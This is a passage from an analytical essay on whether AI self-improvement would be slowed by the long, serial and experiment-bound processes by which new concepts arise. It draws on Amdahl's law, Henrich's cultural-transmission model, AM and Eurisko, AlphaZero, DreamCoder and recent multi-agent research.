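The tasks had no solutions online, and Jaffe and Sherburn designed them so that copying the answer to a similar problem would not earn a high score. A model had to work out which ideas from machine learning suited an unfamiliar problem and change its plans as results came in. Benson-Tilsen's denial no longer holds for this kind of work. But the tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback, and he expected models to look more capable than they are under those conditions. The test also supplied the problems,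 so it measured tactical taste and not how well the models choose what to work on.

Other evidence from 2026 points to a similar boundary. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes strong performance on huge software engineering tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time on tasks of this kind that would take a person years or even decades, and 90% of the time on those that would take roughly hours or days. The AI proofs of 2026 also show great skill with existing concepts, in a field where a computer can check every step.

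Models have done less well when people have to judge the quality of an idea. Anthropic tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, in which experienced researchers had chosen the better proposal. Other researchers agree with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude improved quickly on a related test. At difficult points in real research sessions, its choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Agreement is an imperfect measure because a model with better judgement than the researchers would also disagree with them.

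Some users still report the kind of failure that Benson-Tilsen described. In the LessWrong discussion of *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, one wrote that models seemed to break down whenever the user explored a conceptual confusion with them. Claude had told this user that a random string was as complex as a crystal, when complexity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces each. But a short program can produce a crystal's repeating pattern, whereas a random string has no pattern that would shorten its program. This is one person's experience, and the user admitted that the conversation was probably confusing, but few benchmarks test long discussions of unclear ideas. Robert Wiblin of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours considers the gap between AI performance on clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general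 AI.

Anthropic's research gives some idea of how far skill with existing concepts has taken self-improvement. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that Claude wrote a large majority of the code added to its production software. It also said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. Benson-Tilsen's example would lead us to expect this if AI has taken over most of one part of the work and less of the others. The other parts might be slower because they need new concepts, or equally because experiments and human decisions take time.

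## Whether a long history can be run faster

Premise 3 is that nothing could greatly speed up the social processes that produce new concepts. *Limits to Learning*, an essay from an AI discussion forum, argues for it directly. According to the essay, people and machines alike gain knowledge by trying things out, most new ideas fail, and extra intelligence cannot make up for missing data. Go is an exception because a program can generate its own data by playing against itself. The essay illustrates its argument with a choice between having an IQ of 200 and having immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years.

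The papers are probably the better choice, but somebody has to produce them, and the essay does not show that this must take fifty years. Human trial and error was slow for several reasons, only some of which would apply to a machine.

### Where the time went

Gregor Mendel began crossing pea plants in 1856. In 1866 he published the ratios from which biologists later developed the concept of the gene, but hardly anyone saw their importance until 1900, when other botanists arrived at similar results. The experiments took about eight of the 44 years between 1856 and 1900, and more thought could not have made the peas grow faster. Most of the remaining 36-year delay occurred because few people were working on heredity and even fewer understood what Mendel had found.

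A long conceptual history mixes at least six kinds of delay, and AI affects them differently:

| Cause of delay | Example | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Euler working out how solid bodies rotate | Shrinks it, since machines can think faster |
| Learning by each generation | A physicist's two decades of education | Nearly removes it, since a copy starts with all that the original had learned |
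| Loss in copying | A craft that dies with its last master | Removes it for exact copies of files and models |
| Small numbers of thinkers | The few people who studied spinning bodies | Shrinks it, since a laboratory can run as many copies as its chips allow |
| Waiting for instruments | Astronomers without a good enough telescope | Shrinks the design work more than the building |
| Waiting for experiments | Peas that take a season to grow | Leaves each wait alone, though better choices can reduce their number |

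"Nearly" matters in the second row, because developers still train each new generation of models, which takes months.

The need for instruments and experiments could slow even a very fast thinker. Copernicus's system of 1543 implied that nearby stars should appear to shift slightly as the Earth goes round the Sun. The shift is so small that astronomers did not measure it until 1838, 295 years later. In 1705 Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return in 1758, so testing the prediction meant waiting 53 years.

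But the science continued during both waits. Astronomers had long since accepted on other evidence that the Earth moves, and they used Newton's laws for decades before the comet came back. A wait delays a new concept only if the next step depends on the awaited result, so adding up all the waits in a history would overstate the delay.

### A machine that emulates science

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall accepted much of what the critics say about communities but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) discusses the "bootstrap fallacy", the sceptics' name for the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit. The sceptics had good evidence, since every learning program up to then had eventually stopped improving. Hall asks whether a program with enough learning ability would keep improving.

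An individual human may well be below the level needed for unlimited learning. People take in information slowly, forget much of it, grow old and die. The scientific community does not have these limits, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn in the long run. Its theories at any given time restrict what scientists can see, but it has repeatedly replaced them. Since this community consists of human minds, anyone who could build a machine of human-level intelligence could extend it to emulate the whole community. Unlimited learning would then require no machine more intelligent than a person, provided enough machines worked together as scientists do.

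The most direct answer to premise 3 is that if concepts come from communities, we can build a community and run it faster. Hall predicted that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program would run 1,000 times as fast as a person on hardware of the same cost. It could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

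The prediction relied on computers improving at an optimistic rate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, or about 58-fold in a decade. With better algorithms included, they estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, or about 1,000-fold in five years. But lower costs let developers run more copies, not necessarily faster ones, which matters when each step in a history depends on the one before.

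Hall did not expect a sudden takeoff, because a single mind, however fast and long-lived, might become so set in its ways that it got stuck. Hall contrasts this with Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift when most geologists rejected it. A community has members with many different biases, some of which will suit the problem. Hall therefore thought that unlimited self-improvement would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and that this would slow takeoff.

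Some of Hall's other reasons have held up poorly. Hall expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but programming became one of the first skilled jobs that AI did well. The point about varied minds has held up better. The argument is also incomplete, because a scientific community includes laboratories and telescopes as well as scientists, and even a thousand simulated botanists would still have needed real plants to study.

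### Three channels of self-improvement

Genewein and colleagues develop the idea further by comparing self-improvement with how people became more capable. Besides the genetic channel (better code and hardware) and the memetic one (a growing stock of reusable work), they describe a cooperative channel, in which AI systems divide up work and specialise. This saves resources, which the group can use to grow, and a larger group can support specialists that a small one could not. The memetic channel can also improve the models themselves, since developers can train the next model on the last one's best work.

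Human genes have changed too slowly to contribute much in recorded history, but AI developers can use all three channels at once. Identical AI systems can also share the adjustments that learning makes to their networks without describing what they have learned, whereas a physicist has to put an insight into words and a student has to reconstruct it from them. Genewein and colleagues think it is plausible that the cultural evolution of advanced AI would eventually be much faster than ours.

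The number of artificial researchers can also grow quickly. Training many more human researchers takes years, but an organisation that already had artificial ones could run about 20 times as many within hours by reassigning chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new chips.

The cooperative channel has the least evidence so far. Most groups of AI agents today are copies of one general-purpose model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues say that such groups gain mainly from working in parallel, not from specialising.

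### Copying losses and the number of learners

If people lose something whenever they copy a skill, a community may need a certain size just to keep what it has. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned this idea into a model. Each of *N* people has some level of skill, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies fall short of the original, typically by an amount α. But people make different mistakes and try different things, so their results spread out by an amount β, and a few end up better than the original. The change in average skill per generation is

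Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

The first term is the loss from copying. The second is the gain from being able to choose a teacher from many people whose attempts vary. Henrich draws the results from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. *Explaining the Prevalence, Scaling and Variance of Urban Phenomena* (2016) shows that the best of *N* draws from this curve is on average β ln *N* higher than a single draw, which is where the logarithm comes from. The 0.577 appears because the curve's average lies 0.577β above its peak.

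Skill grows only if the second term is larger than the first, which requires

*N* > exp(α/β − 0.577)

For a skill that is hard to copy, with α/β = 8, the threshold is about 1,670 learners, and about one learner in 3,000 surpasses the person they copied. For an easier skill, with α/β = 2, the threshold is about 4 learners, and about one in eight surpasses the person they copied.

The logarithm also limits how much a larger population helps. With α/β = 8, a population of 4,000 gains 0.87β per generation and a population of a million gains 6.4β. Having 250 times as many learners therefore speeds up progress only about seven times, while making each generation 250 times shorter would speed it up 250 times. If the model is roughly right, an AI community would gain much more from faster rounds of learning than from more learners.

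### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds of other specialised tools. Tasmanians had also once made bone tools. At the Rocky Cape site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and 15 to 1 some 3,000 years later. Soon after, bone tools disappeared from the record.

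About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania at the time of contact. Leaving out children and allowing for the different skills of men and women, Henrich estimates that 800 to 1,000 people could learn a given skill from one another. That is below the threshold of 1,670 for a skill with a ratio of 8, but far above the threshold for easy skills. This would explain why bone tools disappeared while stone tools slightly improved. The cold climate does not seem to be the reason bone tools were lost. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego had a similar climate and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools, but there were at least twice as many of them, and they were in contact with larger groups to the north.

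Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the model and the example. They object that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the most skilled person in the population. If everyone learns only from parents, or copies whatever is most common, population size has no consistent effect on skill. They also say that bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have given up. These were easy to make by breaking long bones and grinding the ends, and Tasmanians went on making harder things, such as woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes (though Henrich calls the canoes crude). They found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of cultural complexity, and only two of these found that population size had an effect.

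Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. If learners copy the best person only a proportion *p* of the time, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *p*. Progress or decline becomes slower, but the threshold stays the same unless *p* is zero. They also argued that most of the negative studies counted the wrong population. The model concerns everyone who shares information, which may include many neighbouring groups, but the studies used census figures for single groups. They added that the theory rests on laboratory experiments and other models, and depends little on Tasmania. The critics (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues) called the Tasmanian effect a red herring in a further letter, *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016).

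Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that small numbers hold a culture back. The mechanism has better support from experiments such as the sorting study, in which populations that could pick out good teachers kept a rare and difficult algorithm. For machines, the useful part of the model is that the threshold depends on how accurately learners copy, which a designer can change.

### Perfect copies

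In the model, perfect copying would let a community preserve its concepts but not add to them. Henrich notes that perfect copying makes β zero as well as α. If every learner ends up exactly like the best one, the average rises to that level once and then stops changing, because improvement comes from mistakes and private experiments.

A machine community can avoid this choice by keeping an exact copy of the best version while other copies try variations, and adopting a variation only if it improves on that version. If one attempt in 3,000 succeeds, a small group may wait a long time for an improvement, but it loses nothing in the meantime, so no threshold applies. People do something similar with books, though a book preserves a skill less completely than a computer preserves a program.

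The variations still have to differ from one another, and copies of one model may keep having the same ideas. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that 20 agents working separately already achieved between 60% and 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved, depending on the task. Diminishing returns alone don't show that agents think alike. In Henrich's distribution, where the best of *N* attempts improves with ln *N*, 20 independent attempts would bring

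ln 20 / ln 100 = 65%

of the gain from 100. The tasks near 94% flattened much sooner than this, either because the agents repeated one another or because there was little left to improve.

Letting agents communicate helped them keep improving for longer. But with 100 agents available, several medium-sized teams did better than one big team or 100 separate agents. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe a similar pattern among people, who innovate most when they are connected but not too closely. A highly connected population may settle on the first good solution and stop developing the others. Electric cars, for example, made up more than a third of American car production in 1900. They largely vanished after Ford's Model T of 1908 beat them on price and range, and they took about a century to return.

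A further experiment suggests that replacing old minds with new ones has some value. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), groups of four agents worked on four optimisation problems. On one problem, agents working in parallel did 21% better than a single agent, but their best score rose by only 1.2% in the second half of the run. Letting agents communicate did not prevent the plateau. Teams began improving again when they discarded their accumulated working sessions and started afresh. On the one problem where separate agents kept improving, a team that restarted this way still finished 15% ahead of them.

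This suggests that teaching each human generation from the beginning was not pure waste, because newcomers have not absorbed their elders' assumptions. A machine that never forgot could have the problem that Hall foresaw for a single long-lived mind. But starting an agent afresh takes moments and leaves the old records intact, while a human community has to wait for people to retire.

### The limit set by waiting

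However fast a community thinks, any waiting that it cannot avoid sets a limit. Let *f* be the share of a history's elapsed time that nothing can shorten, and let *k* be the factor by which machines speed up the rest. A history that once took one unit of time now takes *f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*, so

speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Applied to a conceptual history of 300 years, it gives:

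| Share that nothing can shorten | Rest 1,000 times as fast | Rest a million times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 years | 30 years |
| 1% | 3.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 0.1% | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| None | 3.6 months | 2.6 hours |

In the top row, making the machines another thousand times faster changes almost nothing, as in Benson-Tilsen's example of a project where AI speeds up only one part.

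Premise 3 therefore holds only if *f* is large. If *f* is 10%, the premise holds well enough to rule out a fast takeoff that depends on three centuries' worth of new concepts. If *f* is 0.1%, the premise is false for most purposes. In Mendel's case, growing peas took eight of the 44 years, so *f* is about 18%. A community that did everything else 1,000 times as fast would still have needed about eight years.

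But *f* also depends on which experiment people choose. In the early twentieth century, geneticists began to work with fruit flies, which can produce a new generation in about two weeks, so eight generations take about four months. The share of time that nothing could shorten is therefore smaller than the share people actually spent waiting, and the historical record shows only the larger share.

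### Mathematics, machine learning and biology

Mathematicians can do most of their work by thinking, so *f* should be smallest in mathematics. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that intelligence and routine mathematical labour make up perhaps 90% of the bottleneck there, which would let AI speed the subject up about tenfold. That corresponds to an *f* of 10%.

This may be too high for a community of machines. If the remaining tenth consists of people reading proofs and discussing them, machines would not have to wait for it. As Duraisamy notes, a computer can check some proofs in milliseconds. Deciding whether a definition is fruitful takes longer, because mathematicians have to find out what they can prove with it, but that is also thinking, so a faster community would do it faster. An *f* well below 1% seems possible for mathematics that starts from known mathematics.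 For concepts that came out of physics, such as the cross product, the history also includes some of the waiting that physics required.

Machine learning researchers have to test ideas by training models on a limited supply of chips. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes an economic model in which even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about 30 times as fast. In Amdahl's formula, a ceiling of 30 corresponds to an *f* of about 3.3%. Yudkowsky's guess of a 50-fold speed-up for researchers who think 1,000 times faster corresponds to about 1.9%. Nobody has measured the real value of *f*, but either estimate would allow thirty years of progress in about a year or less.

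One way to think about the figure is to consider the laboratory described in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which has the same total computing power as today's laboratories but far fewer researchers and much less time. If you expect it to discover much less, then a shortage of researchers' time must be limiting progress today as well, and speeding researchers up should help. If you expect it to discover about as much, computing power is the bottleneck and faster researchers would add little.

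The wait for computer experiments can also shrink as the research advances. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient. Better judgement also reduces the number of runs needed. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* accepts that choosing experiments extremely well could partly make up for their slowness, but maintains that the slowest step still limits the whole process. Claude Opus 5.5 already needs less than half the computing time of human experts on the tasks in TasteVal. However, researchers may also need larger experiments as models grow, which would lengthen the wait.

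Biology gives premise 3 its best case. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) estimates that highly advanced AI could speed up mental work by at most about 100 times and physical experiments by at most about 25 times. If a 300-year history consisted of equal amounts of each, it would shrink to 7.5 years:

150/100 + 150/25 = 1.5 + 6 = 7.5

But some physical tasks have a fixed length, which an average for all of them doesn't show. A study that must follow patients for five years takes that long even if a robot sets it up in an afternoon. If a medical concept depended on six such studies, each planned from the results of the last, it would take thirty years, the same as an *f* of 10% in a 300-year history. Researchers might find an early sign in the blood that predicts the five-year result, but they would have to check that it does before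 relying on it.

So premise 3 is weak for mathematics, uncertain for machine learning and plausible for parts of biology. Critics who cite the long history of number or calculus are relying on the cases where the premise is weakest.

### A hundred years of work in four days

Running many agents at once is already a way to compress work. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. The total is

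10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours

A year has 8,760 hours, so this is about 100 agent-years of continuous work, done in less than four days. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work as many hours.

A hundred agent-years spread over 10,000 agents gives each agent less than four days, so neither figure means that the agents compressed a century of history. No line of thought can run longer than those four days unless one agent continues another's work. Parallel work is well suited to trying 10,000 independent routes to a proof, but it doesn't speed up a single route on which every step needs the result of the one before.

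*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives cellular automata as an example of a problem that is serial by nature. A simple cellular automaton consists of rows of black and white squares, with a rule that sets each square's colour from its neighbours' colours in the row above. A large team could divide up the squares within a row and fill it in almost instantly. But for some rules, there is no known way to work out row 1,000 without first working out the 999 rows before it. With such a rule, the team could finish sooner only by filling in each row faster.

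Tests on teams of language models show the same effect in ordinary work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared tasks in which 90%, 50% or 20% of the work could be done in parallel. Amdahl's law limits a team's speed on these tasks to 10, 2 and 1.25 times that of one agent, respectively. Larger teams generally helped most on the highly parallel tasks, as the law predicts, though the results varied with the model.

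*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to the performance of AI research agents that multiplies a logarithmic term for the number of agents by another for the time they have. Under this formula, ten times as many agents bring much less than ten times the benefit, and agents with no time achieve nothing. The researchers assumed the second result when they chose the formula, but it is hard to dispute.

The need for coordination could also limit how fast a long history can be run. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, argues that a field can use extra researchers only as fast as it learns to divide up their work and combine the results. Methods for doing this have usually kept pace with the number of researchers, but they might not if AI multiplied that number within months.

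*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this to work that people share with AI. Agents can do the routine parts in parallel, but one person has to think through the new parts in order, so adding agents soon stops helping. That assumes the new parts need a human. If an AI does them, they still have to come in order, but each one may take less time. The paper also cites Gustafson's law, under which extra processors are often more useful for taking on more problems than for finishing one sooner. For concepts, this would mean exploring many candidates at once, which raises the chance that one is worth keeping.

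How much faster a conceptual history could run therefore depends on how many of its steps required earlier ones. Suppose each step takes a week, however many agents work on it. A history of 20 dependent steps takes 20 weeks, and one of 10,000 takes 192 years. The history of angular momentum from Newton to Rankine has about half a dozen famous steps, but each contains smaller steps that nobody recorded. Nobody knows how many of those smaller steps had to come in the order they did.

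## Machines that built concepts without human examples

If concepts arise only through long social processes, as premise 2 holds, a program working alone without human examples should not be able to form any. Researchers have tested versions of this prediction since 1976, and several programs have done well, though each had some help from the people who set it up.

### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) reviews AM, a program he had written to search for new mathematical concepts, and describes its successor. AM started with basic ideas about sets and lists but no concept of number. It also had 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb for changing and judging concepts. It kept an agenda of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or defining a special case of it. Each task had a rating based on the reasons for doing it, and AM did the highest-rated task next.

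Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, reconstructs how AM got from lists to number theory:

1. AM had a test for whether two lists are equal, and loosened it into a test for whether they are the same size.
2. A heuristic called Canonize looked for a way to turn any two lists of the same size into equal lists. Replacing every item with the symbol T does this, so that (cat, dog) and (7, 9) both become (T, T). Lenat named these rows of Ts "Numbers".
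3. AM restricted its list operations to the rows of Ts. Joining (T, T) to (T, T, T) gives five Ts, which is addition. Multiplication followed.
4. Another heuristic applied whenever some examples of one concept, but not all, were also examples of a second. Some sets of factors were pairs, so AM collected the numbers that had them. These are the primes.
5. AM restricted addition to primes, found that the sums covered the even numbers, and so arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

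After this good start, AM produced less and less of interest. Haase blames heuristics like Canonize, which could not work on their own results. Canonize recognised only a few built-in ways lists can differ, and a row of identical Ts had no structure left for it to use, so it ran only once. Combining a fixed set of concepts once gives a limited number of new ones, so to go further, a program has to combine the results as well.

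Lenat's explanation was that AM's heuristics suited sets but not the new fields it reached, and that it could not invent better ones. He also came to think that AM had succeeded partly by luck. It formed new concepts by making small changes to code in Lisp, a programming language whose designer had drawn on the foundations of mathematics. A small change to the code for a useful mathematical concept therefore often produced another useful one. AM inherited some mathematical culture through Lisp, even without a mathematics teacher.

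Lenat designed Eurisko to fix the shortage of heuristics by treating them as concepts that the program could also change. At first the changes nearly always produced useless rules, because Lisp did not suit heuristics the way it suited mathematics, so he had to create a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts. Eurisko then started with about 200 mathematical concepts and considered another thousand over 500 hours. About 200 of the new concepts proved interesting and 11 were valuable heuristics, but none was a powerful new heuristic for set theory or number theory.

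Eurisko did better at a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. It simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one, and turned the differences into design rules. Most players brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. It won the national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, won again in 1982 with a new design. Every morning, Lenat had removed heuristics that looked wrong. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone.

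Some of Eurisko's discoveries applied only to the game. A hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Eurisko could learn from the simulated battles which ideas won under these rules, but not whether they would be useful anywhere else.

Researchers drew different lessons from the two programs. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its results. Haase thought Lenat had done more follow-up work than was usual in the field. Sceptics about self-improvement often cite both programs because both eventually stopped making progress. Hall replies that evolution is also a search that builds on what it finds, and it did not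 stop at single-celled life. Hall concludes that there must be some way to keep such a search going, but does not know what it is.

### Go and chess from the rules alone

David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program that Yudkowsky cited against Chollet, in 2017. It contains a neural network that looks at a position and estimates how promising each move is and who will win. The program improves by repeating three steps:

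1. It plays against itself.
2. Before each move, it uses the network's estimates to guide a search through possible continuations, and plays a move that the search favours.
3. It retrains the network to predict the search's choices and the winners of the games.

The search looks ahead, so its choices are usually better than the network's first guesses. The network can therefore improve by training on those choices, and the retrained network makes the next search better.

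After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. Someone who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 219,000 games, so the program had about 22 lifetimes of practice, still far less than all the Go players in history have had between them.

During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that human players use, then came to prefer some variations that were new to them. It learned surprisingly late about ladders, which are chases across the board in which one player keeps threatening to capture the other's stones. Human beginners learn about ladders in their first lessons. The ideas of Go can therefore be discovered in a different order from the one people followed, so a conceptual history does not necessarily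 show the order in which ideas have to be discovered.

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. In chess, it took four hours of training to overtake Stockfish, then a leading program that relied on human chess knowledge. After nine hours and 44 million games of training, it played a thousand-game match against Stockfish, winning 155 games, losing six and drawing the rest. The twelve most popular human openings all appeared in its self-play. People had been developing opening theory for about five centuries, since chess acquired its modern rules. AlphaZero needed about 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games so quickly. One chip would have taken about five years, which is still much less than five centuries.

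Self-play also left gaps. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned largely through self-play. Their program won more than 97% of its games, mainly by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones that it wrongly treated as safe. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15. KataGo had played millions of games against itself without exposing the mistake, which an outside opponent soon found. This gives some support to the idea that concepts need other people's criticism, although here the criticism came from another machine.

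### Concepts that grandmasters could learn

AlphaZero's victories at chess don't prove that it formed concepts, because a program can win by calculating further ahead than its opponents. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for concepts inside AlphaZero and tested whether others could learn them. It defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, and required that a learner be able to learn it and use it on new problems.

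AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and many inferior ones. The researchers looked for a pattern of network activity, *v*, that was at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as at the matching step of the inferior lines:

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's activity in the better and worse lines, and the dot product measures how strongly the pattern is present. Among the patterns that met this condition, the researchers chose one that involved as little of the network as possible.

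Most of the patterns were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They used only positions where AlphaZero disagreed with a slightly weaker version of itself. They then tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero by showing it typical positions, and tested that version on other positions. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They also checked whether each concept was easier to build from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. That removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 of every thousand candidates would remain.

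Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

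These percentages fit 12 puzzles per stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. The four players would then have gone from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. That is a clear improvement, but four people is a small sample. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, and no comparison group tried it without the lessons. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson and missed it in a similar puzzle afterwards.

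In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the enemy king, then moved it back to the same square. The pawn move created a weakness that would make it worthwhile, several moves later, to give up the queen for two lesser pieces. Players already knew about provoking pawn moves and sacrificing queens, but AlphaZero combined these ideas in a new way and used them in new situations.

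Schut and colleagues say that AlphaZero's concepts often combine known ones in ways that break with the usual principles of chess. The concepts were therefore new in the looser sense that players had not found them useful before, but perhaps not in the strict sense. They had no names or definitions, and the grandmasters learned them from examples, much as an apprentice learns a craft.

### Naming the parts

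DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, makes its concepts explicit. It solves problems by writing short programs, then looks for pieces of code that many solutions share. It names each useful piece and adds it to a library, so later programs can use it in a single step. It also trains a neural network, partly on problems it generates from the library, to predict which pieces a new problem will need.

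DreamCoder's way of sorting a list, slightly simplified, shows what this achieves. From easier problems it had already learned to keep only the items that pass a test ("filter") and to find the largest item ("maximum"). It combined them into a third concept, the *n*th smallest item: keep every item that has fewer than *n* smaller items in the list, and take the maximum. In the list 9, 2, 7, 1, the numbers have respectively 3, 1, 2 and 0 smaller ones. For *n* = 3, the filter keeps 2, 7 and 1, and the maximum is 7, which is indeed the third smallest. Sorting the list then only requires taking the *n*th smallest item for each *n* from 1 to 4:

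1, 2, 7, 9

DreamCoder found this program in minutes by using its library. Without the library's named parts, the program is so long that finding it by trying programs one by one would take far longer than the age of the universe. This is a small case of cumulative culture with a single member, since each concept makes the next one easy to reach. Given 60 laws and formulas from physics, DreamCoder started with arithmetic and general operations on lists. It built up basic vector operations, such as adding two vectors, and used them to express most of the laws. However, Ellis and colleagues supplied the laws, so DreamCoder did not have to find out which quantities in nature were worth relating.

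DreamCoder solved fewer problems when Ellis and colleagues switched off library learning, so its gains did come partly from the concepts it learned. The evidence from later systems is weaker. LEGO-Prover uses a language model to prove theorems and stores useful intermediate results for reuse. Ian Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2024) studied it and a similar system and found that both systems hardly ever reused what they had stored. The improvements seemed to come mainly from giving the models more chances to correct themselves and compare answers. In a closer study of LEGO-Prover (2025), its advantage over simply prompting the model disappeared once the researchers accounted for the extra computation.

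AM kept making new concepts, but not ones worth having. George Tsoukalas and colleagues (2025) returned to this problem of deciding which concepts are interesting. In their system, a language model writes and revises the formula that scores new mathematical concepts. These formulas guided the rediscovery of elementary number theory better than hand-written ones did. But the language model had read human mathematics, so this is weaker evidence about what a machine can do alone.

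### Accumulation across artificial generations

AlphaZero and DreamCoder formed concepts without a community, but a community might have done better. Jonathan Cook and colleagues tested this in 2024 with agents that learn by trial and error, on tasks such as remembering a sequence or finding the best order in which to visit places. Each new generation could watch an agent from the previous one, but also had to learn for itself. Over several generations, these agents did better than agents that had the same total experience in one lifetime.

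The benefit depended on how much the agents relied on their teachers, because those that relied too much did not go beyond them. This result agrees with the experiments on people, in which extra practice alone replaced only part of what a community provided. It supports the social half of premise 2 but not the word "long", since a generation of these agents lasts only as long as a training run.

### Debate inside one model

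A single model may also contain something like a community. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On 8,262 problems, one such model, DeepSeek-R1, was much more likely than a similar model without reasoning training to write questions to itself, change its point of view and reconcile conflicting ideas. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for its longer answers. DeepSeek-R1 also showed more of these behaviors on harder problems.

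To test whether the conversation helps, Kim and colleagues altered a smaller model's internal activity while it solved arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one answer is

(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32

One pattern of activity usually accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". Strengthening it raised the share of correct answers from 27.1% to 54.8%, while pushing it the other way lowered the share to 23.8%. Other patterns associated with conversation helped much less.

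Surprise may just prompt a model to check its work, and the altered model did check far more often. A second experiment gives better evidence that conversation matters. Kim and colleagues first trained copies of a small model on either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems correctly, then rewarded them for accuracy and correct formatting. After 150 steps, the copies trained on dialogues solved 40% of the puzzles, and those trained on monologues solved about 18%. With another small model, the figures early in training were 38% for dialogues and 28% for monologues. A copy of that model trained on neither eventually caught up, after it had developed the habit of debate by itself.

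All these models had already learned from human text, so the study doesn't test whether a machine can form concepts without culture. The training experiments also used small models on simple tasks, and another AI did most of the work of identifying conversations in the reasoning. Still, the study suggests that a single model can get some of the benefit of arguing with other people in the time it takes to write an answer. If premise 2 is right that concepts need proposal and criticism, both may happen much faster in a model than among people.

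### Would a social intelligence explosion be slower?

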